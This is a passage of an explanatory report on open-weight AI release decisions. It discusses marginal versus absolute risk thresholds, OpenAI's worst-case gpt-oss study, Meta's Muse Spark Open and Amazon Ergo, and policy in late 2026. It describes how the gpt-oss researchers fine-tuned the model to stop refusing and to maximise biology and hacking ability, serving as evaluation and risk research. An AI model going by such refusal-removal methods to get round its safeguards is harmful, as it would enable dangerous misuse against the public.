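Even when developers use the right baseline, a series of releases can be harmful in total even if they judge each one harmless. Suppose they all agree to publish only models that score at most 5 points above the best open-weight model on the dangerous skill. If the best open score starts at 60, five successive releases that each add 4 points would all follow the rule and bring open models to 80, the same score as the closed model in the example.

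Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In the example, an absolute limit of 75 would stop the fourth release, which scores 76.

Such a limit works only while every capable developer respects it. If one publishes a model that scores 80, another does little for safety by withholding a model that scores 78. Unlike a sudden jump, gradual releases let defenders respond to each model before a stronger one arrives. A rule that limits only the size of each step doesn't ensure they have time to respond, since it would allow five steps in five months as readily as five in five years.

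### OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the possible harm from open-weight models by measuring how often they refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues argued that this method tests only the published version of a model, which a determined attacker would modify.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers therefore modified it as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a model of this quality from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They didn't publish the retrained models.

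The main closed model was OpenAI's o3, and the open-weight models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent the most someone could get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
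| Biology, four of OpenAI's tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly better on one, level or slightly better on the others |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking contests and simulated networks | No better on any test | Not compared |

Retraining greatly improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Retraining barely helped with hacking, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

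OpenAI rates a model's dangerous abilities against a threshold it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but didn't significantly advance what was possible, and these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

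The comparison with o3 can't show that the marginal risk is low, because the public had no access to a version of o3 without refusals. It is more useful for judging absolute capability. If o3 was below the threshold and the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable, then gpt-oss was probably below it too. The case for a small marginal risk depends on comparisons with other open-weight models, and there were none to compare in hacking.

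Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. They didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps in a real attack, and some had error margins of several points.

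Another reason for caution is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, although SecureBio took part and outside reviewers, including METR, gave feedback. The results also cover only what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025. People still have the weights, and better training methods or software could let an attacker do more with them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same general point about comparisons at release, and proposes agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new evaluation.

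Even so, the study is a good example for other developers because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into and published the comparisons on which the decision was partly based.

### Muse Spark Open and Amazon Ergo

More recently, Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework, which covers "the most severe risks". The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will follow.

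| | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Biology and hacking | The most severe risks in Meta's framework |
| Preparation for release | Safety training and filtered training data | Additional safety training |
| Retrained version | Tested in biology and hacking | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Basis for the decision | Comparison with open and closed models, and OpenAI's threshold | Meta's thresholds |

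Meta's reports on closed models in the same family show why the third row matters. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* lists three risk areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated that model "high risk" before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released it because several layers of protection had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". The first Muse Spark also depended on protections around the model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged it acceptable for release in Meta AI, the company's own product.

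Muse Spark Open is the next version, 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). If it is at least as capable as 1.1, it probably started at "high risk" too, but it has no filters on Meta's servers to reduce the risk. According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, the extra training makes the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This should help against misuse of the published version as it is, but we can infer little from it about a retrained version. Meta released the model with software support for further training, which is useful to honest developers but makes a test like OpenAI's more important.

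The marginal risk of releasing Muse Spark Open may still be small. Lambert ranked it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in performance, and people could already download both. To confirm that the marginal risk is small, Meta would have to retrain all three models in the same way and then compare them on the dangerous skills themselves.

Amazon Ergo shows why an overall ranking isn't enough. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' general index, nine points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. But in Amazon's results, Ergo was the best open-weight model on FrontierSWE v2, a public coding test, with 31.5% against 30.2% for GLM-5.3 and 29.3% for Kimi. It also led on Amazon's in-house test of very long jobs, with 20.5% against Kimi's 13.1%.

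These tests measure useful work, and Amazon wrote the second one itself. But the same pattern could occur with a dangerous skill, and a developer that looked only at the general index would then conclude that its model added nothing.

Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

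### The case for publishing

Publishing weights also has benefits, including some for safety. It makes experiments easier to repeat and lets outside researchers test a model without the developer's permission. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety filters on closed models can make some research impossible. For example, researchers who simulate how people behave online may need a model that produces the abusive language real people use. Some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, often require the training data as well.

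Local control is valuable to organisations with confidential records, such as hospitals and banks, and Amazon cites customer demand for it as a reason for publishing Ergo. Local use no longer always requires a data centre, as Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers.

Open weights can also spread power more widely. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, while users of an open-weight model can choose differently. Smaller companies can build products without paying to train a model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. They also worry that if too many products rely on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws caused widespread security problems because so many computers used the same kinds of processor.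 But they doubt that open models will do much for competition among the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

A fair decision considers only the benefits a release would add, just as it considers only the added risks. If a better open-weight model already exists, another one adds less to research or competition than the first did. It can still add something if it is cheaper to run, has better terms or comes from a supplier that more organisations trust. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, so a release like Muse Spark Open or Ergo could give local control to organisations that wouldn't use Kimi.

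Much of this benefit doesn't require publishing the weights. A developer could share them with selected researchers under contract, or install the model on a hospital's computers while keeping legal control of the copies. Such arrangements reach fewer people, and the developer chooses who they are, so they are a poor substitute for competition or independent scrutiny. They make most sense when the model would clearly be better at a dangerous skill than any model whose weights are already public.

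### Company frameworks and government rules in late 2026

Company frameworks leave the decision to the developer and differ in how they treat open weights. OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it could do little once the weights were public. Meta responded to the same problem with extra safety training. Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", according to Semafor, but suggested testing all powerful models, open or closed.

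The White House's voluntary testing framework still excludes open models, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 too late to influence its release. The developer of a closed model can still add safeguards or withdraw the model after a late test, so early access for testers is more valuable for open models.

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024, shortly after negotiators agreed on the law. Future policy is uncertain. Moore (2026), in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*, reports that Amazon's December release came amid worries about a global crackdown.

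National rules are also limited because a country can restrict its own developers, but people there may still be able to download a foreign model. If American companies stopped releasing weights while Chinese companies continued, the best downloadable model would be about as capable as it is now, since the current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese.

### What reasoning and factual scores can contribute

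Developers can use reasoning and factual accuracy scores as a first filter. If a candidate model outscores every downloadable model on them, the developer should finish testing it for dangerous skills before releasing any weights.

The gpt-oss study offers some evidence that general scores are informative. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on the biology tests, but the two models performed about equally once trained not to refuse. In hacking, most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, so a model with stronger general skills might have succeeded.

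GLM-5.3's rapid gains from security training showed that a modest reasoning score can't rule out a dangerous skill. General scores also don't measure what retraining could add or how well prepared defenders are.

Factual recall deserves more attention in release decisions than it usually gets. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge about the world more than on reasoning. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones most clearly in recall. An open-weight model that closed this gap could therefore add more risk in biology than one that only did better in mathematics contests. Web search would reduce the difference, so a developer should test the candidate and the existing open-weight models with the same search tools.

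The hallucination rate also matters, because a novice attacker who can't recognise a false instruction benefits from a model that admits when it doesn't know, just as an honest user does. Wallace and colleagues measured only test scores, but they named hallucination and ease of use among the factors that could make one model riskier than another with the same score.

The developer, or a government that regulates it, has to decide how much marginal risk to accept for the benefits of releasing a model's weights, and no test score can settle that. Accuracy tests can help estimate how useful the model would be to a hospital, and tests of dangerous skills can help estimate how useful it would be to people attacking the hospital. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing benefits against marginal risk, doesn't count the downsides of keeping a model closed,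 and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.
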